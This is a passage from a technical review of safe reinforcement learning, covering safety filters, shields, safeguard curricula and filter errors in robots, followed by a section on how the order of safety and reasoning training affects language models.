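The second number is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times the first. Since the slack $\zeta$ can be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the slack as a fraction of its maximum. Strict safety requires 4 times as many samples with half the maximum slack, 100 times as many with a tenth, and 10,000 times as many with a hundredth.

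The reason is that estimates are never exact, so to be sure of meeting the requirement, the algorithm has to aim for one that is stricter by a small margin $\Delta$. It can gain this margin by following the safest policy on a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of runs, which can lower the return by up to $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To keep this loss below $\epsilon$, the margin can be no more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the algorithm must estimate safety at least that accurately. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\zeta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the margin is 0.1. Estimating to within 0.1 instead of 1 takes 100 times as many samples, which is exactly the ratio between the two formulas.

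The gap also appears when agents have no simulator and must learn by acting through episodes of $H$ steps. For this setting, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives bounds of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ if small violations are acceptable and $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if they aren't. The strict bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also has a factor of $1/\zeta^2$.

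These results show that strict safety can slow learning, but they don't compare different orders of learning. Vaswani and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier to handle reward and safety together. Their "zero violation" guarantee also covers only the finished policy's expected total, not individual runs or what the algorithm tries in the simulator.

Their algorithm does need to know $\zeta$, though, and they show that a preliminary round of about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ samples is enough to estimate it to within a factor of 2. This is a fraction $(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2$ of the total for strict safety, or one ten-thousandth for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, again leaving out constants and logarithms. In this setting, roughly estimating how safe the agent can be takes very few samples compared with finding a strictly safe policy whose return is close to the best.

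### When the correction changes the best policy

Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that this projection can make the final policy worse than the best safe policy. This result seems to contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem.

Suppose a car's Q-function favours steering 6 degrees to the right, but there is a post in that direction. Angles of up to 4 degrees are safe, as are those of 9 degrees or more. Projection chooses 4 degrees because it is closer to 6, even if 9 degrees leads to a much faster route. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues solve this by skipping the projection and picking the safe action with the highest Q-value.

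The two results are compatible because the agents learn different things. In Gros and colleagues' example, the agent chooses an action as if nothing will correct it, and the projection changes the action afterwards. In the filtered MDP, the agent learns what each proposal leads to after the correction, so it can learn that proposing 9 degrees earns more reward than proposing 6, and propose 9.

Two experiments suggest how much it can matter whether safety measures are in place during training. PS2-RL's tracking was 41 to 45% worse when the projection was added only after training. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulation, an agent trained without a filter or a penalty earned a return of 222 on its own but only 200 with the filter added. Part of that loss was unavoidable because the agent had earned some of its return outside the permitted area, but an agent trained with the filter earned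 214.

For policies that output an action directly, Gros and colleagues correct the learning signal instead. They multiply the gradient by a matrix that removes the directions the constraints block. The matrix leaves the gradient unchanged where the constraints don't apply and makes it zero where they leave no freedom. The zero is correct, because a small change in the proposed action wouldn't change the executed one, but an agent that keeps proposing very unsafe actions in such a state gets no indication there of how to improve. That could slow learning, although Gros and colleagues study the final policy rather than learning speed and don't measure how large the effect typically is.

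### Starting with a loose limit

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of learning order. The other method in Yang's thesis comes closer, because it keeps the algorithm the same and varies only the point at which the safety limit becomes strict. It reverses the usual two-phase order by having the agent first learn to perform well under a loose limit, which tightens as the agent improves.

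The designer chooses a list of cost limits, and the algorithm uses the highest one that doesn't exceed the agent's current cost. With limits of 100, 50 and 25 and a current cost of 80, the algorithm uses 50. The Lagrange multiplier then rises in proportion to $80 - 50 = 30$, whereas with the final limit of 25 it would rise in proportion to 55. Once the cost falls below 50, the algorithm uses 25. Reward therefore has more influence on the policy early in training than it would if the limit were 25 from the start.

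Starting with a loose safety limit is meant to avoid getting stuck with a policy that is safe but useless. Yang illustrates this by minimising $(x-\pi)^2/50$ subject to $-5\cos x \le 0$. The permitted values of $x$ form separate intervals, and the best permitted points are $\pi/2$ and $3\pi/2$. An ordinary Lagrangian method that started far from these points stopped in a permitted interval far from the best value. With a loose limit at first, the method could cross the forbidden gaps, get close to $\pi$ and then move to the nearest permitted point. Similarly, a car might have to learn to drive fast before it learns to drive safely if every intermediate policy would crash.

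Yang compared this method with PPO and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier on three Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds each. With this method, return rose much faster early in training, while cost fell more slowly. Final return was higher at a similar final cost on most tasks, but did not improve significantly in the box-pushing task. In two simulated driving tasks, the advantage in return grew with the target speed, but at 5 metres per second the agent never became safe.

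This is direct evidence that enforcing a strict limit from the start can slow learning and lower the final return when a single policy learns both objectives. A looser limit leads to more unsafe behaviour during training, which Yang accepts because the training is meant to happen in simulation. The experiments don't include a safety critic or recovery policy learned in advance, so they don't show whether a loose limit would perform better than either.

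### A schedule of safeguards

An agent can also stay safe throughout training while its safeguards change. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Training wheels and a parent's steadying hand both prevent injury, but keeping the training wheels on forever would hold the child back.

Their method, CISR, has a teacher with a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention is a set of trigger states around the danger and a rule for where to put the agent, called the student, when it enters one. The student earns no reward for a step on which the teacher rescues it, and it must keep its rescues under a limit. The interventions end after training, so the student has to learn to be safe by itself. If the trigger states completely surround the dangerous ones, any sequence of interventions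 keeps the student safe, so the teacher only has to find the sequence that leads to the best final policy. It tries a sequence on one student after another, adjusting it according to how well each performs.

The first test was Frozen Lake, a grid in which the student has to reach a goal without falling into the water. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Two "soft" interventions put the student back where it was one step earlier, and a "hard" one sends it back to the start. Ten students trained under each arrangement:

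- With only the hard intervention, students didn't explore enough to reach the goal.
- With only a soft intervention, they learned about the goal safely, but their performance levelled off because they had learned to rely on being able to undo mistakes.
- With no intervention, they learned sensible policies, but slowly and with thousands of failures.
- With CISR's schedule, which began with a soft intervention and switched to the hard one, they outperformed all the others.

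In the second test, Lunar Lander, the student has to land a spacecraft without crashing. Its two interventions confine the craft to a narrow or a wide funnel above the landing pad:

| Safeguard | Final return | Successful landings | Failures per student in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 183.0 | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 210.6 | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 233.8 | 88.4% | 1.6 |
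| None | 236.3 | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |

Using either funnel alone lowered the final return. The narrow one made early learning quick but kept the student from experiencing much of the environment, while the wide one made learning slow. With the schedule, the student did almost as well as one with no safeguards and rarely failed. The same schedule worked for students with noisy sensors and for students with a smaller network, whose returns were slightly higher than those of unprotected students of the same kind.

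The fixed safeguards are the clearest case here of protection that slows learning or stops it early. Part of the problem is that they are removed after training, so a student trained with soft resets then faces an environment where resets no longer undo its mistakes. A filter that stays on, as in Oh and colleagues' method, avoids this mismatch, but it might not solve the exploration problem that the hard reset caused, because students that never get near the goal can't learn how to reach it.

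The two tests also gave different results on whether safeguards should start out lenient. On Frozen Lake, the best schedule went from a forgiving reset to a harsh one, somewhat like Yang's tightening limits. On Lunar Lander, the best schedule started with the tighter funnel and then gave the student more room. Both schedules began with conditions that made exploration easier and ended with conditions closer to the real task.

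The students' learning curves don't include the training used to find the schedule. For Frozen Lake, Turchetta and colleagues trained 30 students first. If a good schedule halved the training each later student needed, it would take 60 more students to save as much training as those 30 runs used. The search might be worthwhile for a manufacturer training many similar robots, but not for a single robot.

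### Results by what each study counted

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues (SQRL) | Second phase | Faster and more stable |
| Oh and colleagues, Circle | Second phase | Much faster with the rollout-based filter |
| Oh and colleagues, Goal | Second phase | Little gain |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Task training with a ready-made filter | Fewer steps, but about five times longer per step in the main simulation |
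| Yang, subgoals with a planner | Both phases | Fewer steps and more reward |
| Vaswani and colleagues | All samples | No slower if small violations are acceptable, slower if none are |
| Gros and colleagues | Final policy only | Can be worse if learning ignores the projection |
| Yang, loose limit first | All training | Reward rose faster, cost fell more slowly |
| Turchetta and colleagues, one fixed safeguard | Each student's training | Slower learning or a lower final return |
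| Turchetta and colleagues, learned schedule | Each student's training, without the search for the schedule | Better than no safeguard on Frozen Lake, about equal on Lunar Lander |

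## What goes wrong when the safety layer is wrong

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter doesn't lower the best achievable return, but a learned filter is never perfect. It may pass an unsafe action (a false accept) or block a safe one (a false reject). It may also detect a danger but fail to get the agent out of it. Even a filter that judges every action correctly can cause problems if the task policy learned without it or later has to act without it.

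Published results rarely separate these faults. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots for a two-player game in which each robot tries to cross the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained task policies behind the filter. These policies won more games than the eight other methods tested, but they still broke a safety rule in 10% of games, and in 12% in a version with an attacker and a defender. Some of these violations may be false accepts and others failed rescues, but the paper gives no separate rate for either, or for false rejects.

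The rates of false accepts and false rejects are hard to measure because doing so requires knowing which actions were really safe. An accident can expose a false accept, but a false reject is hard to detect because the blocked action is never carried out. Ju and colleagues measured both errors for their fall predictor, but they counted whole episodes rather than single actions and tested only in simulation.

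### How rare errors add up

Suppose a safety layer passes a fatal action once in every 10,000 steps, and the misses are independent. The agent survives 1,000 steps with probability $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$, so its chance of failure within those steps is 9.5%. Wu and colleagues ran a real robot at 50 actions a second, and at that rate 1,000 steps take 20 seconds.

| Fatal misses | Failure within 1,000 steps | Within 10,000 steps | Within 100,000 steps |
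|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 steps | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 steps | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of failure at 1% over an eight-hour shift at this speed, the layer could let through no more than one fatal action in about 143 million.

Real errors tend to cluster. A critic that is wrong about one doorway is likely to be wrong every time the robot goes through it, so a robot that uses the doorway daily soon fails, while one that never uses it has no failures. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide for any particular robot, and a test that leaves out the doorway finds no errors.

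### Why unsafe actions pass

A critic learns from the states the agent reached in the first phase, but the second phase teaches the agent to go to other states. Suppose a critic misjudges 0.1% of the states in its training data, all of them in one part of a building. If the new task takes the robot there 50 times as often, the critic misjudges 5% of the states the robot encounters. SQRL's theorem excludes this problem by assuming that the first phase covers everything. The violations on Recovery RL's surgical robot seem to have come from dangers the critic missed.

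One remedy is to keep training the critic while the task policy learns. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a learned filter and a task policy side by side. It keeps old unsafe and near-unsafe examples in a large store, because the critic could otherwise forget them as the task policy improves. It also lets the backup policy, which is meant to minimise harm, control the robot for part of some training runs, so that the critic has data on what that policy actually does.

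More data can't help if the cost signal omits a harm. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost for hitting a shelf but not for spilling a chemical. A critic that predicts this cost perfectly will allow an action that spills the chemical. It will also score perfectly in any test that uses the same cost signal, so someone has to notice the omission by other means. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez argue more generally that an agent can't be safe if its objective differs from the true one, however good its algorithm is. They therefore also require a way for people to intervene, although they don't think an emergency stop alone makes an agent safe.

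The agent may also be unable to observe the hazard. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, address this by tracking the set of all states the agent might be in, called the belief support. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical, and one of them has a staircase at its east end. Their shield blocks the robot from going over the east end even if it is 99% likely to be in the corridor without stairs. If the robot then sees a sign that exists only in the corridor without stairs, the algorithm removes the corridor with stairs from the set and the shield lets the robot continue.

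The shield permits an action only if every belief support (the set of states the agent might be in) that could result is "winning". A belief support is winning if some policy can avoid all the bad states and eventually reach a goal state, both with probability 1, whichever of those states the agent is really in. This depends only on which transitions are possible, so the shield still works if the model has the wrong probabilities but the right transitions. If the specification only lists states to avoid, the model may also include transitions that never happen. But if it omits one that does happen, such as a route to a second staircase, the guarantee no longer holds.

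Carr and colleagues tested this on six small grid problems with five learning algorithms. The shielded agents never violated the specification. Giving an agent the belief support as an extra input, without the shield, helped it learn but didn't make it safe. In one problem, the agent must escape a faster robot and can use a move to scan the whole grid. At one point the shield blocked two of its moves because of where the other robot might be, and the agent scanned instead.

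Finally, training for reward can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a filter blocks 999 of 1,000 unsafe actions in some state, and the one it passes earns more than any safe action. A random agent hardly ever takes that action, but an agent that maximises reward learns to take it every time. A test on random actions would therefore greatly underestimate the risk. The agent has less incentive to take the unsafe action if a violation ends the episode, because it then loses its later rewards. The incentive is strongest when the harm comes late or doesn't reduce the reward.

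It is hard to tell how often reward draws the policy towards the critic's errors. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the car had some violations even with the value-based filter, but the number of violations doesn't show whether reward had this effect. A more direct test would compare the filter's false accept rate on random actions with its rate on the trained policy's proposals. Wu and colleagues look for such errors in advance by training the filter against an adversary. This finds only the weaknesses that the adversary discovers, and it can miss many, since violations still occurred in 10 to 12% of games.

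### When the agent can't escape

In one of Recovery RL's block tasks, the recovery policy had taken over before most of the violations. The warning may have come too late, the recovery policy may have been too weak, or the violation may already have been unavoidable. A better safety layer could have prevented the first two kinds of failure, but could only have limited the harm in the third.

A filter that looks for the nearest safe action gives no answer when there isn't one. The filter in *FAITH* handles both cases with a single objective. It replaces the task policy's proposal $a_{\text{task}}$ with an action $a$ that minimises

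$$\lVert a - a_{\text{task}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\; Q(s,a) + \delta\}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted peak harm, the highest value a harm function will reach from now on. Positive values count as violations, and $\delta$ is an extra margin. If some actions are safe by this standard, the second term is zero for those actions, and with a large $\lambda$ the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. If no action is safe, the second term is positive for every action, and a large $\lambda$ makes the filter favour the one with the least predicted harm.

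Zhang and colleagues show that the predicted harm of the chosen action exceeds the minimum by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two actions. Choosing a more harmful action can reduce the first term by at most $D^2$, so $\lambda$ times the extra harm cannot exceed $D^2$. For a control between −1 and 1, $D^2$ is 4, and with $\lambda = 100$ the excess is at most 0.04. However, the bound applies only to predicted harm, and it assumes exact minimisation, whereas the real filter is a network trained to approximate it.

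In one test, a simulated humanoid robot had to stay clear of a person while being pushed. It kept its balance under a light push, but under a strong one it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. No one had programmed a falling manoeuvre, but the harm function measured how far the robot intruded on the protected region, so falling elsewhere was acceptable. A harm function that measured only damage to the robot could have led it to protect itself instead of the person.

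In a walking task, the humanoid with a safety filter had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter. If that rate is per episode, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 episodes is about 39%.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat unavoidable violations as a matter of degree. In an environment with randomness, hardly any state is completely safe, so a strict division into safe and lost states would leave almost nothing on the safe side. Their method, RESPO, instead estimates $\varphi(s)$, the probability that a violation will occur even if the agent follows the safest policy. It then maximises

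$$(1-\varphi)(V - \lambda V_c) - \varphi V_c$$

where $V$ is the expected return, $V_c$ is the expected discounted cost and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. When $\varphi = 0$, this is the ordinary Lagrangian objective with a cost budget of zero. When $\varphi = 1$, reward disappears and the agent only minimises cost. At $\varphi = 0.9$, reward still counts, but with a tenth of its usual weight.

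RESPO also multiplies each update of $\lambda$ by $1-\varphi$. With a zero budget, an ordinary multiplier would rise whenever the agent incurred costs that no policy could have avoided, and would eventually make the agent too cautious everywhere. In RESPO, these costs hardly affect the multiplier.

RESPO and *FAITH* differ in what they minimise once a violation is unavoidable. RESPO minimises total harm, because an agent that minimises only the peak has no reason to end a violation quickly. If a car has already slid three metres off the road, the peak is the same whether it returns at once or keeps driving on the grass two metres from the road. But minimising total harm favours one step with a harm of 10 over twenty steps with a harm of 1 each, which would be the wrong choice if a harm of 10 were a fatal impact. Peak harm is therefore a better measure for collisions, while total harm is better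 for exposure to heat or radiation.

Ganai and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, whenever an agent can return to states from which it can stay safe, an optimal RESPO policy does so with the least discounted cost. The proof requires a discount factor close enough to 1. The algorithm converges only to a local optimum, and it doesn't prevent violations during training because it learns all its components at the same time.

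In tests on simulated robots, RESPO usually earned the most reward of the constrained methods while keeping safety costs low. On one button-pressing task, an earlier method that minimises peak harm earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

The estimate of $\varphi$ must be updated at the right speed. If it is updated too quickly, it measures how unsafe the current policy is rather than how safe the best policy could be. If it is updated too slowly, $\lambda$ may become very large before the estimate is accurate. In experiments, both problems produced agents that were too cautious and earned little reward.

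### When the filter blocks safe actions

A false reject causes no immediate harm, but it can stop the agent from doing its job. SQRL's agent, for example, was too cautious when turning a cube. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an ablation on a task in which a cart has to reach a goal while balancing a pole. With one term removed from the filter's training objective, the learned filter still protected the system but was too restrictive, and control performance fell.

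A penalty for getting close to danger can also keep agents from completing their task. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) simulated teams of robots that had to cross an arena without colliding. One method they tested, CBF-RL, penalizes robots based on how they approach obstacles and each other. With three robots and four obstacles, every route to a goal passes close to something. With CBF-RL, at most 0.2% of the robots reached their goals in the simpler simulation, and about 12% did in a version where robots have momentum.

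An agent can also freeze because earlier decisions, each of them safe, have led it into a place it can't safely leave. Suppose a robot enters a dead-end alley and patrol robots then block the exit. The robot can stay safe forever by standing still, so a shield that only lists states to avoid won't keep it out of the alley. Carr and colleagues' shield therefore also requires that a goal remain reachable. An agent that keeps trying every permitted action then eventually reaches a goal, though there is no limit on how long this takes. In their escape problem, an agent that moved at random with the shield reached the exit in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without it.

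False rejects also tend to be permanent. Suppose an action has a true risk of 2%, but the critic estimates it at 12% and the threshold is 10%. The filter blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the estimate. If the critic instead underestimated the risk of a dangerous action, the agent would take it and eventually have an accident, which would raise the estimate. Learning from experience therefore removes false accepts more readily than false rejects, and a filter that keeps learning may become steadily more restrictive. Data from similar actions can counteract this, which is an advantage of SQRL's preference for actions just under the threshold.

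A more deliberate solution is to enlarge the safe set gradually. The agent starts in a region known to be safe, measures how safe the edge is, and uses an assumption about how quickly safety can change to work out how much further it can go. For example, suppose a robot falls on slopes steeper than 25 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. From a point where the slope is 10 degrees, the robot can safely move 3 metres. If it measures 20 degrees there, it can safely move only 1 metre further in the same direction.

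This method depends on the assumed rate of change. If the slope can change by 10 degrees per metre, it could be 40 degrees after the first 3 metres. If the assumed rate is higher than the true one, the robot stops too early, and the false rejects remain. The robot also can't cross an unsafe gap to reach a safe area, and it can only move to positions that have a safe way back.

Measurements are noisy too, so the agent usually has only a statistical guarantee that each expansion is safe. If each expansion independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one error in 100 expansions is 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, the chance of error in each expansion would have to be about 0.01%. SOOPER's guarantee covers all its episodes together, but it relies on known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change. A designer can also plan the expansion in advance, as in the Lunar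 Lander experiment, which began with a narrow safe funnel and later widened it.

### When the task policy doesn't know about the filter

As Rao and colleagues point out, a task policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep steering towards a boundary while the filter pushes it back. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call the resulting oscillation chattering. They measured it by how much the control inputs changed over a flight, and tested how it depends on $\alpha$, the weight of a penalty for the size of the filter's corrections:

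| Training | Change in inputs, with filter | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 16.4 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 9.4 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 7.5 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 3.8 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 3.0 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Training with the filter made the flight smoother, and a larger penalty made it smoother still but reduced the return somewhat. An agent trained without a filter, but with a large enough penalty for violations, also flew more smoothly, with a score of 3.2. In tests, having the filter consider two steps of the policy's proposals instead of one reduced chattering for all the agents.

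In competitive games, an unfamiliar filter can also make policies win less often. Wu and colleagues added their filter to four sets of policies that had trained without it. In the symmetric game, the filter raised the share of games without a violation by 3 to 22 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the attacker-defender game, three of the four win rates fell, in the worst case from 68% to 46%. The policy with that drop didn't become safer either, as its share of games without a violation stayed at about 69%.

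According to the paper, these policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their tactics. The policy trained behind the filter won 77.5% of its attacker-defender games. On a real robot against a human opponent, it completed its task in 7 of 10 trials in each role, with violations in 2 of the 10 trials as attacker and 1 of the 10 as defender. Ten trials per role are too few to estimate precise rates, but they show that training behind a learned filter doesn't eliminate violations.

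### When the filter is gone

The last column of the drone table shows the opposite problem. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent's return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 when it had to fly without the filter. Suppose a drone is close to a boundary and the filter turns every outward command into "hover". A command to fly outwards slowly and a command to do so at full speed have the same result and earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer either. The difference matters only when the filter is off. A penalty for corrections fixes this by making the more dangerous command earn less.

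With $\alpha = 10$, the average return was the same with and without the filter, though the results varied much more without it. All the agents still broke constraints without the filter, but larger penalties reduced the number of violations. PS2-RL's quadrotor was also unsafe without its projection.

Engineers may still want to remove a filter. A central filter for a team of robots has to consider every pair, which means 3 pairs for three robots and 190 for twenty. In experiments by Gadipudi and colleagues, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step for twenty robots, a third of the available time, and it needed every robot's position and proposed action. A separate policy on each robot took 0.6 milliseconds and used only local observations.

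Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots with SAC behind a safety filter, then removed the filter. All the robots reached their goals, but collisions happened in 98.3% of episodes. The researchers give two reasons for the collisions. First, SAC can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter hides their consequences. Second, the filter prevents near-collisions during training, so the data contain no examples of how to get out of one.

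Implicit Q-learning, the algorithm used in LexiSafe, addresses the first problem by learning only from actions that the robots executed. For the second, the filter is distilled into the policy, which learns to imitate the filter's output in artificial states where robots are close to obstacles or each other and moving closer. No robot has to enter these states during training.

| Training | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
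|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |

All the policies trained with three robots and four obstacles. The crowded test had sixteen robots and two obstacles. Learning only from safe actions removed most collisions in the training setting but none in the crowded test, where the robots entered states that the data didn't cover. Distillation made the larger difference. Distillation alone was safest with sixteen robots, but 92.6% of them reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method.

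The full method, with local observations, had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with one or three robots. Even if all 1,800 were equally difficult, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 at the 95% confidence level. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

The theory behind distillation distinguishes small errors from rare ones. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from the edge of its safety margin, which is negative once it has crossed the edge. The filter lets the robot approach the edge at a speed of at most $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is now a fixed rate that the designer chooses. Beyond the edge, it makes the robot move back at a speed of at least $\alpha|h|$. If the policy's speed is never wrong by more than $\nu$, the robot can't cross the edge by more than $\nu/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and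 an error of at most 5 centimetres per second, this limit is 5 centimetres. At that distance, the filter makes the robot move back at 5 centimetres per second or more, so the error can't push it any further. The errors don't build up, however long the robot runs, and the robot won't collide if the margin is wider than 5 centimetres.

Large errors that happen rarely are a different matter, because the chance of meeting one grows with time. If the policy's errors are small only on average, Gadipudi and colleagues bound the probability of being in a given kind of collision at any one step by

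$$\frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the width of the margin and $C$ limits how much more often the robots visit any kind of state than the training states include it. With $C = 10$, a typical error of 1 millimetre per second, $\alpha = 1$ and a 10-centimetre margin, the bound is 0.1% per step. Over 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, these bounds add up to 100%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem also applies only to robots that can change speed instantly. For robots with momentum, an extra term can use up most of the margin, so the evidence for their safety is experimental.

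Removing the filter gradually can also help. Carr and colleagues trained agents behind their shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. During gradual removal, the agent was occasionally penalized for an action the shield would have blocked, while most of its actions remained protected. Averaged over the six problems, agents had 502 violations after learning if the shield was switched off suddenly and 5 if it was removed gradually. Agents that never had a shield had 1,023, and those that kept it had none. Gradual removal led to 27 violations during learning, so it suits problems where a few accidents are acceptable.

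### Choosing among the remedies

The most direct protection against a critic's errors is to simulate the fallback policy before each action, as PS2-RL and Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter do. With an exact model, a poor fallback policy can only make the check reject safe actions, but with a wrong model, unsafe actions can pass. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the simulation assumes it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The simulated car stops in 10 metres, so the check passes with an obstacle 11 metres away. If the road is wet and the real car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres and hits the obstacle.

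An ensemble of several critics needs no simulator. The filter can block an action if any critic classifies it as unsafe. If five critics each miss 1% of dangers independently, all five would miss the same danger only once in 10 billion cases. But critics trained on the same data tend to miss the same dangers, so the real benefit is much smaller. An ensemble can also block many more safe actions than a single critic. If each critic wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, and these errors are independent, the five together block 9.6%.

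Calibration sets the threshold using data that the critic wasn't trained on. Suppose an engineer has 99 unsafe examples and sets the threshold just below the lowest risk estimate among them. A new unsafe example from the same source is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it has the lowest estimate and can pass is at most 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 unsafe examples, and a single one with a very low risk estimate could push the threshold so low that hardly any action passes. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, but training for reward can make them differ.

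A robust margin allows for some error in the model or the critic. For their real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the model's predictions with recorded flights. The largest error was 0.1267, but because there were many outliers, they designed the filter for errors of up to 0.0515, the average plus three standard deviations. This left the drone more room to fly than designing for the largest error would have, but gave no guarantee against the outliers. They also softened the filter's constraints so that it always had a solution, which is why a few violations occurred even during protected training.

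Updating the critic during the second phase is the only one of these remedies that can respond to dangers nobody anticipated. But the critic usually learns about those dangers from the accidents it was supposed to prevent, and updating it does little to correct the filter when it blocks safe actions, because the agent never tries them. Updating the critic also changes the filter while the task policy is learning, so Oh and colleagues' convergence result, which requires a fixed filter, no longer applies.

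## The order of safety and capability training in language models

A robot's safety critic can stay fixed while the task policy learns, because the two are separate networks. A language model usually uses the same network to solve problems, write code and refuse dangerous requests, so any later training can change how safely it behaves.

### The stages of training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for robots, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the network is the policy. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model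 learns to write answers that the second network scores highly. Reinforcement learning can also reward correct answers to tasks that can be checked, such as maths problems or code that must pass a test. Developers use this method, or fine-tuning on worked solutions, to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

Safety training can happen at any of these stages. Developers can add refusals and explanations of harm to the pre-training text, fine-tune on examples of refusals, ask people which answer is less harmful, or reward safe answers.

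Training language models differs from training robots in two other ways. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, but people, or models trained on their judgements, have to judge whether an answer is harmful. Also, a harmful answer written during training usually hurts nobody. Robots learn safety first mainly to have fewer accidents while they practise, which matters much less for a model that only produces text. It does matter if the model practises on live computer systems.

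### Safety training after reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when safety training comes last. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning a general assistant, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions. They then fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as answers. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of thought.

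Reasoning accuracy in the table is the average over three maths and science tests. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
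| Reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as how far reasoning performance falls below its level just before safety training, or zero if it doesn't fall. By this definition, the tax was 30.9 percentage points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. With DirectRefusal, the model lost more accuracy than it had gained from reasoning training. This may be because the model learned from the short thoughts to think less about everything, including maths.

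The loss of accuracy varied between models. On a reasoning model from DeepSeek with the same number of parameters, training on SafeChain lowered accuracy on a science test by only 1 point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO, it lowered accuracy by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples lower accuracy less when they resemble what the model already writes, and SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model.

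The choice of safety data can greatly affect a model's reasoning even if the order of training stays the same. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned about as well after fine-tuning on STAR-1, but did noticeably worse on hard maths after fine-tuning on SafeChain or a third dataset. Changes to the training method may also help. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model merging, which combines the weights of several models, was the best remedy in an earlier comparison, though a slight loss remained.

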